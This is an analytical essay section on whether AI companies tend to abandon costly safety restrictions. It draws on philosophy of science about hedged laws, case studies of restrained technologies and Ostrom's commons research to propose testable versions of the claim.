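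This may be more useful to people who design restrictions than a forecast about any one company. If usefulness pressure is only a tendency, they can ask how large a fine has to be to outweigh it, whereas if the pressure always won, a larger fine would only delay the restriction's failure. For the developer in the model, the expected fine must exceed $25 million a year when the rule costs $100 million, and $75 million when it costs $150 million.

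## The view that the claim as usually worded cannot be tested

Some sceptics object to the usual wording of the claim, which is roughly "companies eventually abandon any restriction that makes AI less useful, unless something interferes". This wording fits any outcome, so nobody can use it to predict what will happen. If a developer drops a safety rule that makes its AI less useful, people who believe in usefulness pressure count that as support. If the developer keeps the rule, they can answer that it will drop the rule later or that something must have interfered. These sceptics don't argue that usefulness pressure is weak.

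Philosophers of science have argued about sentences of this shape for decades, because economics, psychology and biology are full of them.

### False or empty

In 1993 the philosopher Marc Lange presented the problem as a dilemma. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) illustrates it with the rule that the price of a product rises when demand rises and supply stays constant. Taken literally, the rule is false, because sellers may not notice the extra demand, or a natural disaster may disrupt the market. You can add exceptions for these cases, but the list never ends. If you instead add "so long as nothing interferes", you may be claiming only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

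The problem is the word "interferes". If an interference is anything that stops the price from rising, nobody could observe a price that failed to rise without one, so the rule is true by definition and predicts nothing.

Advocates of the claim about AI face the same choice. Taken literally, the claim is false if a small developer keeps one costly rule until it goes out of business. If advocates add the clause, they can say that the bankruptcy interfered.

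Earman and Roberts object to such a clause only when nobody can spell it out and it stands for "we-know-not-what". They don't object when a physicist says that a heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, because the physicist is assuming that nobody is hammering on its ends and could say so if asked.

Earman and Roberts worry mainly that people can change what counts as interference once they have seen the results. Astrologers who hold that, ceteris paribus, birth time determines personality can insist that only a trained astrologer knows when the link applies. Earman and Roberts think a whole scientific community could tacitly do the same, and that its members' later agreement would not show that the test had been honest. The only safeguard they see is to state the content of a law, with no vague escape clause, before testing it.

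Lange is more trusting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of someone who claims they can run a four-minute mile but adds an exception after every failure: not on this track, not on sunny Tuesdays in March. Lange thinks scientists behave better because their training teaches them which disturbances matter. Economists don't list a comet that wipes out all life on Earth as an exception, although it would affect prices, because comets strike too rarely to matter for economics.

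That may be a fair defence of economists, but it is weaker for people who argue about AI restrictions, because they have no common training to settle what the clause covers. Regulators, lawsuits and worried employees are also far more common than comets, and people disagree about whether they interfere with the AI business or are an ordinary part of it.

Earman and Roberts would accept a hedged law that was roughly true in most of the cases it was intended for, provided scientists could say exactly what "most" and "intended" meant. The laws of thermodynamics meet this standard, but physicists don't usually hedge them. In economics and psychology, where people do hedge their laws, they can rarely define those words exactly. Earman and Roberts therefore treat a hedged law as a "work in progress", a hunch that a similar but precise generalisation holds. This seems the right way to treat the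 claim about AI, since its usual wording can be untestable even if the hunch behind it is correct.

### Five ways to protect the claim from evidence

Published predictions often have milder forms of the faults below. For example, Hermle and Leicht forecast that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They said which policies they meant but gave no date and no measure of inconvenience. The following cases are invented, and each has only one fault.

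A developer forbids its chatbot to give advice on drug doses, then lifts the ban after two years. A commentator says the ban must have become too expensive. When asked how she knows, she says that the developer dropped it. No case could disprove her rule that companies drop expensive restrictions, because she calls a restriction expensive only after a company has dropped it. The ban may well have been expensive, but perhaps the developer lifted it because it had found that the advice was accurate. To show that the ban was expensive, she would need evidence from before the change, such as sales figures or customer surveys.

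Another developer has refused for twelve years to sell face recognition to the police. Someone who expects it to give in can say that it hasn't done so yet, and could say the same after thirty years. His prediction would be false only if the company kept refusing for as long as it existed. Until then, he can count any surrender as support without ever having to count the refusal as evidence against his prediction.

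A third company doesn't let its shopping agent spend more than $50 without asking the user. Two years later it raises the limit to $55 to keep up with inflation, and in the same revision it bans the agent from taking out subscriptions. If any amendment counts as abandonment, the company has abandoned its restriction, even though the new version is stricter in one important respect. Companies revise most of the policies they use, so under this definition the restrictions most likely to survive are those that people have forgotten. Anthropic had revised its responsible scaling policy eight times by July 2026, and each revision would count as abandonment.

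Suppose a music company won't let its AI imitate living singers. Before launch, its analysts estimate that the rule will cost $40 million a year in lost sales, and people who believe in usefulness pressure say that such an expensive rule can't last. Six years later the rule is still in force. They now say it can't really have been expensive, because the singers' goodwill must have been worth more than the lost sales. Even if they are right about the goodwill, it is a separate cause that works against the pressure, and it doesn't change how much revenue the company gives up. If a rival had offered imitation singers and hardly anyone had paid for them, that would be a good reason to lower the $40 million estimate, whether or not the rule had survived.

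Finally, suppose someone says that companies drop costly restrictions "unless something stops them". When one company keeps a costly restriction, he points to its strict regulator. A second company has no regulator, so he points to its cautious insurer. A third has neither, so he credits the founder's conscience. A fourth keeps its restriction long after its founder has left, and he attributes that to habit. Each explanation could be right, but he listed none of them beforehand, so no company that kept a restriction could have counted as evidence against his claim.

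### Explaining each exception with independent evidence

The best defence of a law with unlisted exceptions comes from the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey, who in 1995 compared the phrase "other things being equal" to a cheque. Anyone who adds the phrase to a law promises to explain each exception by some factor independent of that law. They don't have to list the factors in advance, but they must give the explanation when an exception turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Pietroski and Rey as saying that if the promise can't be kept, the cheque was "no good to begin with".

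Earman and Roberts describe the account as having three conditions. The law must use terms that could appear in a genuine law, which excludes artificial terms made up to fit the data. Each exception must have an explanation that also explains something else, which rules out causes invented to cover a single failure. There must also be at least one actual case in which the law explains the outcome or an independent factor explains the exception.

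Someone who says that usefulness pressure defeats restrictions "unless" something stops it, without listing the exceptions in advance, would need independent evidence for each exception. If they credit a regulator, they should be able to point to other signs of its power, such as fines that similar companies have paid. They can credit the founder's conscience if she has also turned down profitable work that no rule forbade. If the only evidence of her conscience is that the restriction still exists, they haven't explained why it survived.

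Earman and Roberts found that an absurd sentence, "ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity", meets all these conditions. A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains both why it doesn't and how it responds to heat. There is the same kind of independent explanation for every other sphere that doesn't conduct.

An equivalent for AI would be "companies abandon restrictions announced on rainy days, unless something interferes". When one of these restrictions lasts, a regulator, an insurer or a lack of customers will usually explain it, and there will be plenty of independent evidence for that explanation. The claim could therefore meet the conditions even if rain made no difference to what companies do.

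According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schurz proved that this is a general weakness. On Pietroski and Rey's account, a hedged law amounts to little more than the claim that every outcome has some identifiable cause that determines it. That claim is too weak, because the supposed cause needn't be relevant, and too strong, because some outcomes are partly a matter of chance. James Woodward showed that on accounts like theirs, "all charged particles accelerate at a rate of *n* metres per second squared" is true for any value of *n*.

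Woodward's example shows that adding a deadline is not enough to fix the claim about AI. "Companies abandon costly restrictions within a week, unless something interferes" would pass too, because there will be some explanation for every restriction that lasts longer.

Asking for independent evidence is still worthwhile because it exposes made-up excuses. But to show that lost usefulness matters and rain doesn't, researchers have to compare restrictions that make AI much less useful with those that barely affect its usefulness, and restrictions announced in the rain with those that weren't.

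### Which mechanism, and in which world?

Strevens's *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges* (2012) offers a different defence, which ties the clause to a particular mechanism. On his account, "ceteris paribus, ravens are black" describes the effect of ravens' natural colouring process. Grey ravens would not count against the claim if biologists discovered that an industrial pollutant had blocked that process, but the claim would be false if ravens were naturally grey. Biologists can therefore make a real claim about ravens without knowing everything that might disturb their colouring.

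Strevens shows the limits of this protection with the Phillips curve, the relationship that many post-war economists saw between higher inflation and lower unemployment. Later, inflation and unemployment rose together. A defender could say that the relationship holds as long as people's expectations about inflation stay constant. Strevens answers that the economists were describing the actual economies of the post-war West, where expectations could easily change, so their claim was false.

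Someone who predicts that competition will wear down AI companies' restrictions is in the same position. If she means the actual industry, with its regulators and anxious employees, she can't defend a failed prediction by saying it would have come true without them.

She also has to choose a mechanism, because advocates of the claim have described several, including lost customers, impatient investors and the fear of losing influence to a less careful rival. If she means that managers drop rules that lose them customers, a clear counterexample would be a company that keeps such a rule even though nobody outside is pressing it to.

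### Telling real qualifications from empty ones

Hausman uses the claim that horses have six legs to explain why some "ceteris paribus" qualifications are legitimate and others aren't. Nobody should be able to defend that claim by adding the phrase. A legitimate clause picks out a real condition, and the law must hold wherever that condition is met. He adds that the condition may include only factors that bear on the outcome, as a change in tastes bears on what people buy. Otherwise "ceteris paribus" could mean "when the horse has six legs", and the claim would be true of every horse that met the condition.

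The qualification "unless a regulator is likely to fine the company more than the restriction costs" is legitimate, because fines affect what companies do and people can look them up. "Unless the company is one that keeps its promises" could also be legitimate, but only if there is a way to identify those companies without checking whether they kept the restriction.

Hausman thinks it fits the practice of economics better to keep the generalisation simple and state separately where it applies, an approach he takes from Woodward. Before using the generalisation, an economist then checks whether the case falls within the stated range. He warns that people may respond to each failed prediction by shrinking the range and never question the generalisation. He says that someone who has to keep shrinking the range may eventually do better to give up the generalisation, but he doesn't say how much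 shrinking is too much.

In *El problema con las cláusulas ceteris paribus en economía*, Marqués criticises Hausman for not explaining how one could use evidence to judge a generalisation with vague qualifications. The criticism is fair while the qualifications stay vague, but it is much weaker once someone has written them down before looking at any outcomes.

### Repairing the sentence

Earman and Roberts think social scientists can often do without hedged laws. They suggest instead stating that two factors are correlated in a specified population when certain other specified factors are held equal. They point to Paige's 1975 research on political activity among people who worked the land between 1948 and 1970. The factors held equal include how near the farmers were to progressive urban parties. Research like this can help explain events without establishing a law.

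Kowalenko, in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, takes a similar approach to medical research. Teams in Australia, Norway and Britain tested the breathing of newborn babies and found signs of weaker lungs in those whose mothers had smoked during pregnancy. The Norwegian team adjusted for the baby's age, sex, weight and length, and for family income, the mother's education and the parents' allergies. Kowalenko argues that "other things being equal" in such a finding means only that the factors on the researchers' list are equal. By leaving other factors off the list, the researchers imply that on present evidence those factors don't matter, which other researchers can then check.

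The usual claim about AI can be repaired in the same spirit, one fault at a time.

> Companies eventually abandon restrictions that make AI less useful, unless something interferes.

"Companies" and "restrictions" could cover almost anything, so the first step is to choose a population that somebody could list in full.

> Developers of general-purpose AI models eventually abandon written restrictions they placed on their own products between 2023 and 2025 if the restrictions make the products less useful, unless something interferes.

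An advocate can no longer cite only the restrictions that failed. But nearly every restriction makes a product slightly less useful, so the claim also needs a measure of how much usefulness each restriction takes away. Assessors who don't know what happened to a restriction could estimate this from records made when it was adopted.

> Developers of general-purpose AI models eventually abandon written restrictions they placed on their products between 2023 and 2025 if assessors estimate that the restrictions cost them at least 5 per cent of yearly revenue, unless something interferes.

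The 5 per cent is arbitrary, and another figure would do as long as researchers chose it first.

"Abandon" has to mean that the restriction stops having effect, so raising a spending limit from $50 to $55 doesn't qualify. "Eventually" can become "within five years of adoption", a period that ends for the last of these restrictions at the end of 2030.

A testable version would replace the remaining phrase, "unless something interferes", with a list of what must be equal. It would also include, for comparison, restrictions that reduce usefulness less.

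> Between 2023 and 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models placed written restrictions on their own products that no law required. Within five years, developers will abandon a larger share of these restrictions that reduce yearly revenue by at least 5 per cent than of those that reduce it by less than 1 per cent, when the restricted capabilities are about equally dangerous.

If developers abandoned 9 out of 30 restrictions in each group, this sentence would be false. Researchers would still have to decide how large a gap between the groups they would need to see before believing it was true. To establish what is "about equally dangerous", they would also need experts to rate the danger without knowing the outcomes.

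The repaired sentence covers far less than the original. It doesn't apply to governments or armies, and even if it were true, most of the costly restrictions might survive. Anyone who meant something else can write another sentence, for example about governments, with its own measure of cost and deadline.

People who favour restrictions say that restrictions work when there is the political will, and this slogan has the same fault. If a government keeps a ban on some use of AI for twenty years, they say it had the will, and if it lifts the ban after two, they say it lacked the will. In both cases they infer the will from the outcome. To test the slogan, they would have to measure political will at the start, perhaps by the number of inspectors per company the government paid for in the first year, and predict that bans with more inspectors would more often still be in force ten years later.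 They would be wrong if those bans survived no more often than the others.

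## The view that costly restrictions often last, given the right conditions

People who hold this view accept that lost usefulness gives companies and governments a reason to drop restrictions. They think other causes outweigh that reason quite often, and that people who design restrictions can learn which ones. Their evidence is mostly a list of technologies that somebody could have profited from but left alone. The theory behind their view comes from research on villages that share fisheries, forests and water.

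### Three technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collects cases of this kind in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if an actor "might have expected to capture substantial value from pursuing a technology" but did not pursue it because of concerns about harm that wouldn't directly affect that actor. A company that shelves a product because it fears lawsuits doesn't qualify. Researchers look for promising candidates, then record how much value the actor gave up and why. This method can produce examples of restraint, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody collects the failures alongside them.

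Jeffrey Heninger wrote the project's three case studies, all published on the same day in 2023. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* covers geoengineering, and the other two cover nuclear power and vaccine trials.

Heninger studied a kind of geoengineering that involves spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. He estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and, by mid-century, prevent $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage. No country has tried it. For decades climate scientists treated the subject as taboo, and only one or two papers a year appeared. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Researchers planned two experiments in the stratosphere after 2010 but carried out neither. Heninger attributes this to scarce government funding and campaigns by environmental groups.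 Stopping the tests also prevents deployment, because large countries won't deploy a technology that nobody has tested outdoors.

One start-up, Make Sunsets, ignored all this and launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. A few balloons can't cool a planet, and in December 2024 the field still consisted of modelling and a handful of small outdoor experiments, as Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reported. But the launch openly breached the restriction, and scientists in the field who disapproved could do little about a company that didn't need their approval.

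France gets 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, but Italy voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 put the cost of that decision at over €50 billion and began planning new reactors. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. Italy's restriction survived a serious attempt at repeal, so it is better evidence that costly restrictions can last than a rule nobody has challenged.

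A German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel reversed that decision, then restored the phase-out after Fukushima. Heninger cites an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was an estimated $0.2 billion a year.

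The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulator kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger calculates that under different rules nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. Switching a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year.

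The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them. These trials take about two months, whereas in ordinary trials researchers have to wait for people to catch the disease. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials, but researchers didn't run one until regulators had approved several vaccines. Heninger estimates that quicker use of challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months and saved the United States alone $0.8–1.8 trillion.

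He doesn't count challenge trials as fully resisted, because ethics committees have approved dozens of them for other diseases. Such trials are now standard practice for testing vaccines against malaria and dengue, according to Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery*. The requirement to get a committee's approval, however, has lasted in the United States since 1974. It delayed Covid-19 challenge trials but did not stop them.

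### How much did the decision-makers give up?

The trillions in these studies are gains to the whole world, but usefulness pressure depends on what the decision-maker would gain, which is usually far less. Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa, who summarized the lessons of the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He can't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

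Heninger estimates that geoengineering would bring a large country a net gain of around $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the global benefit. A coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building levees. There may not even have been a gain. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reported a September 2025 warning from more than 40 experts that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences. If they are right, governments gave up very little by not pursuing it.

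The American nuclear figure depends on comparing nuclear power with coal. Heninger finds that the direct saving would be marginal over natural gas, which grew from 24 to 40 per cent of American electricity between 2010 and 2022. Much of the remaining benefit is cleaner air, which power companies cannot charge for.

Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by selling their vaccines two months earlier. Korzekwa isn't sure, because demand wasn't changing that quickly.

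The two-month saving is also doubtful. Heninger assumes that researchers could have finished preparing a challenge trial by July 2020, but he also writes that preparation takes at least eight months. Eight months from March 2020 is November, when the ordinary trials finished. He also gives a six-month estimate, which he calls very speculative. It assumes that researchers would skip the preparation and expose volunteers directly to sick people. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study with a similar estimate, a saving of one to eight months, but *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that such trials might not have sped up vaccines at all.

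Germany's $1.6 billion a year is the most reliable estimate, because the plants were already running when the government closed them, so it doesn't depend on how well an untried technology would have worked. It is also much smaller than the headline figures. The three studies are decent evidence that restrictions can survive a cost of billions of dollars a year, but weak evidence that they can survive a cost of trillions.

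### Conditions that help a restriction last

Korzekwa thinks that social attitudes towards a technology and its regulation strongly affect whether anyone pursues it. He expects that Pfizer would have lost its standing in the medical community, and might not have survived as a company, if it had defied regulators and medical ethics by infecting volunteers with Covid-19.

He also thinks it helps if the people who make the decision don't share in the profits. An American ethics committee gets little of the prestige when research succeeds and much of the blame when it goes wrong. Drug regulators are in a similar position. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to drop its safety rule, the largest number was the $100 million a year in regained profit. A committee like this wouldn't count that profit when making the decision. Most of the restrictions AI companies have adopted for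 themselves lack this protection, because the company that decides whether to drop the rule would also profit from dropping it.

Timing also matters, because scientists have the most influence over a technology while it is young, when politicians and the public have little else to rely on. The taboo on geoengineering worked in a small field with almost no money in it. Korzekwa doubts a taboo could work for AI, which already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it.

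A restriction can also reduce the pressure against it. Technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them, so a country that stops building reactors stops learning how to build them cheaply. After some decades, nuclear power looks like a poor investment there, and fewer people want the restriction lifted. This could make the hazard fall over time, as it does in the more favorable rows of the earlier table of survival rates. The effect is weaker if other countries keep building and their experience spreads.

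Memorable accidents and scandals seem to help restrictions last. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa can't tell how much these events caused the restrictions and how much they just give campaigners persuasive examples.

Exemptions may also help a restriction last, because they make the rest of the rule easier to keep. More than 38 countries ban or restrict the pesticide DDT, according to Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?*, but the Stockholm Convention of 2001 still allows its use against insects that carry disease, where it is most useful.

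Korzekwa sees two further difficulties in restricting AI. First, inspectors would soon notice someone building a nuclear reactor, but they might not be able to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. Second, two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. So a restriction on AI could work as well as the American restriction on reactors, which allows only the occasional new plant, and still fail at its purpose.

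Even that restriction may be weakening. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the current nuclear revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for power, and that the supposed race with China has become a pretext for discarding safety thresholds. The institute campaigns against the revival, so its account is one-sided. If it is broadly right, a restriction that lasted for decades is weakening as electricity becomes more valuable, which is what someone who sees usefulness pressure as a tendency would expect.

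### Technologies that nobody remembers

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has assembled a much longer list. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas has put the total at about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

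Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the projects that were cancelled. Some cancelled projects may have left no public record. When people hear of one, they tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. This is the mistake of concluding that a restriction gave up little because it lasted.

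Someone looking for restraint can just as easily mistake ordinary project failures for it. Maas accepts that some actors stopped because the technology looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political infighting. He finds concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure only "in a few cases", and those cases matter most here.

The electric car is a disputed example. Maas writes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. In an online comment, Gietelink Oldenziel called the masculinity explanation deeply implausible and blamed the batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. The two explanations overlap, since a short range makes a car less suited to touring. Neither involves a restriction,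 because people remained free to make and buy electric cars.

Mechanised sawmills in England are a better example. According to Maas, investors avoided them for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A restriction can evidently last a long time without enforcement if people think it is the law.

Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than self-interest alone would predict. He also lists features that helped restraint in the past and that AI mostly lacks, such as a long development period with nothing to sell before the product is finished. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next.

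### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

A famous precursor to the argument that competition wears down restrictions is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which Hardin (1968) imagined herders sharing a pasture and concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $150 of damage to the grazing, which all ten share equally. The owner loses only $15 and comes out $85 ahead, so every herder adds a cow. Each then earns $100 but loses $150, and each would still gain by adding another.

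Until the 1980s many scholars believed that people in this position couldn't organise themselves, and recommended government control or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared institutions that had lasted with ones that had failed. The lasting ones shared general features, which she set out as eight design principles, but their specific rules, such as the length of a fishing season, varied.

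*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 91 later studies. It scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from people who weren't presenting new evidence.

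They also coded 77 individual cases, recording whether each condition was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split some principles in two and left a condition blank where the original study was unclear. The table gives the success rates for seven of the eleven conditions they coded.

| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
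|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Users' benefits in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Government respects users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
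| Local bodies nested within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

These differences are large, and all but the last are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They are also the kind of evidence that the sceptics about untestable claims ask for, because Cox and colleagues counted failures as well as successes and examined each condition separately.

The main weakness is that the coders relied on what the original researchers wrote, and those researchers usually knew the outcome. Someone who knows that a fishery collapsed may look harder for gaps in its monitoring. Cause and effect can also be reversed. Agrawal and Chhatre, whose work the review describes, studied 95 community forests in India and found that the ones with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in poor condition. Cox and colleagues recommend a "probabilistic,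 rather than deterministic" reading, in which the conditions make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

Some of the research they reviewed also supports the claim about usefulness pressure. Bardhan studied 48 irrigation communities in south India and found less cooperation in those with more connections to towns and markets. Cinner and McClanahan found suggestive evidence from Papua New Guinea that villages near markets had overfished the more valuable species. A fish is worth more to someone who can sell it, so a limit on fishing costs that person more. Market access can also weaken cooperation by making villagers less dependent on the resource they share.

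### Would the same conditions work for AI companies?

Berkes and Young, two of the critics Cox and colleagues discuss, doubt that principles drawn from small communities apply on a larger scale. Cox and colleagues had no data on larger systems and could say only that some of the principles might carry over.

A few of the conditions look achievable for AI. The companies that build the most capable models are few enough to list, and a treaty or industry body could set graduated penalties and a way to settle disputes. Monitoring would be harder, because a developer can't see what a rival is training, whereas farmers who take turns irrigating can watch each other take water.

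Hardin's pasture also differs from AI in who suffers when a restriction fails. All the damage to the pasture falls on the herders, so they have a shared interest in limiting how many cows they graze. In the earlier AI example, dropping the safety rule earned the developer $100 million a year but did $1 billion of damage, of which only $20 million fell on the developer. Suppose there are five such developers, and the damage each one does also costs each of the others $20 million. If all five drop the rule, each gains $100 million and loses $100 million. Even if they trusted one another completely, they would have no financial reason to keep the rule, although dropping it would cost everyone else $4.5 billion a year.

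An agreement among these developers would therefore not be enough. Someone would also have to hold them responsible for the harm to outsiders, through fines or the courts. If the danger is an AI that could kill everyone, developers who believe in that danger are in the same position as the herders.

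## What observations would count against each version

In 2011 Italian voters kept a costly restriction on nuclear power that their government was trying to end. Anyone who thinks usefulness pressure always defeats restrictions has to explain this result. Someone who thinks it does so nine times in ten doesn't, because they already expect some exceptions. Someone who thinks it only tends to defeat them could even count the attempted repeal as support. So people need to say which version they hold, and what would make them give it up, before they argue about cases.

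| Version | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Strict law: actors abandon every costly restriction within ten years | One costly restriction still in force after ten years |
| Statistical: actors abandon nine in ten costly restrictions within five years | Clearly more than one in ten still in force after five years |
| Comparative: actors abandon costlier restrictions sooner or more often | Costlier restrictions that last as long as cheaper ones, or longer, when enforcement and age are the same |
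| Tendency: cost always pushes towards abandonment | No effort to loosen a restriction that costs a lot, or no response when its cost changes |

The periods are arbitrary, but the first two versions need one, or the answer to every survivor is "not yet".

Suppose researchers match twenty restrictions that greatly reduce an AI's usefulness with twenty that barely reduce it. If the first group lasts just as long as the second, that would count against the comparative version, even if actors eventually abandon all forty. Researchers should match the groups on enforcement only at the start, since any later lobbying against inspectors is part of the effect of lost usefulness.

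Counting the restrictions that survive can't refute the tendency version, because usefulness may still be pushing against all of them. Evidence against this version has to come from checking whether that pressure exists.

If a rule costs a company $100 million a year, somebody there probably wants to loosen it. That person may write a budget proposal, hire a lobbyist, ask for an exemption or design a product that falls outside the rule's wording. Finding none of this would count against the tendency version, but only if researchers had records where it would show up. Ten years of board minutes might be enough, but press releases wouldn't be. A lack of lobbying would also be weaker evidence where repeal looks hopeless.

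A change in the cost of a restriction makes a better test, especially if the change comes from outside the company. If a rival starts earning a lot from the forbidden feature, the restriction costs the company more in lost revenue, while the danger and the regulator's budget stay the same. Efforts to loosen the restriction should then increase, even if they fail. If they stayed flat after many such changes, the tendency would be hard to believe in.

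### When a survivor counts

A restriction may last because nobody much wanted to do what it forbids. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that most treaties ask for only slightly more than states would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties, with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement wasn't very important. They imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras make no more mistakes after losing 75 per cent of them, when the orchestras may just have switched to easier music.

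Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. States that know this will mostly sign shallow treaties, so their good record of compliance is weak evidence of how they would treat deep ones.

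A restriction that lasts counts against the claim only if someone estimated the loss it would cause before knowing how long it would last, and if that loss falls on whoever decides whether to keep it. An AI company's promise not to sell something it never planned to sell doesn't count, because the company loses nothing by keeping it. Restrictions on geoengineering fail the second condition, because the trillions of dollars that geoengineering might save would be spread across the world rather than go to whoever decides.

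The holder of the restriction must also be free to drop it. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) advises researchers choosing "negative" cases, such as countries that had no revolution, to include only those where the outcome was possible. The peace between Bolivia and Nepal, for example, teaches researchers little about the causes of war. When a statute forbids a company to sell something, the company can break the law but can't repeal it, so researchers should treat the legislature as the holder and ask what it would gain by repeal.

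The forbidden option also has to be feasible. A company that promised in 2015 never to let a chatbot manage a customer's investments would have given up almost nothing, because chatbots couldn't do the job. The five or ten years should start when chatbots became able to do it. Feasibility is often a matter of degree, and *Negative Case Selection* notes that the possibility principle is less suited to probabilistic theories than to theories built from yes-or-no conditions. For the statistical version, it may be better to record how feasible the option was than to exclude every doubtful case.

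Finally, a restriction has survived only if people are obeying it. A ban on training with customers' emails hasn't survived if engineers have been using the emails for three years, even if the ban is still on the company's website. An audit is much better evidence than the text of the policy.

OpenAI's offline-training rule, only days old at the end of October 2026, doesn't yet count as a survivor for any version with a deadline.

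### When an abandonment counts

An ingenious advocate could use those conditions to disqualify every restriction that survived. Applying equally strict conditions to cases where a restriction was abandoned protects against this.

To test the claim, a restriction must have been in force, which probably excludes ChatGPT's first months without web access. Its estimated cost must also have been high before anyone dropped it. But the cost may not be why it ended. A developer might forbid its chatbot to discuss medicines, then narrow the ban after finding that the chatbot won't tell people what aspirin is. Another might restrict a feature for fear of fraud, then lift the restriction after two years of testing show that the feature doesn't help fraudsters. Both rules cost money, but a developer indifferent to money would have dropped them too.

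When a company abandons a rule, that is good evidence of usefulness pressure only if the rule was working as intended and the danger still looked about as serious as before. The company shouldn't judge this itself, because the pressure Karnofsky described could lead it to sincerely conclude that a risk has gone away. Outside experts who don't know whether the rule was dropped would be better judges.

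The comparative version needs less of this sorting. Rules that reduce usefulness only a little can also be clumsy or rest on exaggerated fears, so some rules in both groups will be abandoned for these reasons. This would distort the comparison only if these flaws were more common in one group. They may be, because a broad, badly written rule is likely to reduce usefulness more than a precise one.

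### How many survivors are too many?

If the statistical version is true, each costly restriction has a 10 per cent chance of lasting five years. If researchers find ten restrictions that meet the conditions, and the cases are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of them last five years is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from ten, multiplied by 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

| Survivors among ten | Chance if 90% really fall |
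|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% |
| 1 | 38.7% |
| 2 | 19.4% |
| 3 | 5.7% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% |

Two survivors in a set of ten would be unremarkable. Four or more would occur in only about one set in 78, so finding four would be reason to seriously doubt the 90 per cent figure.

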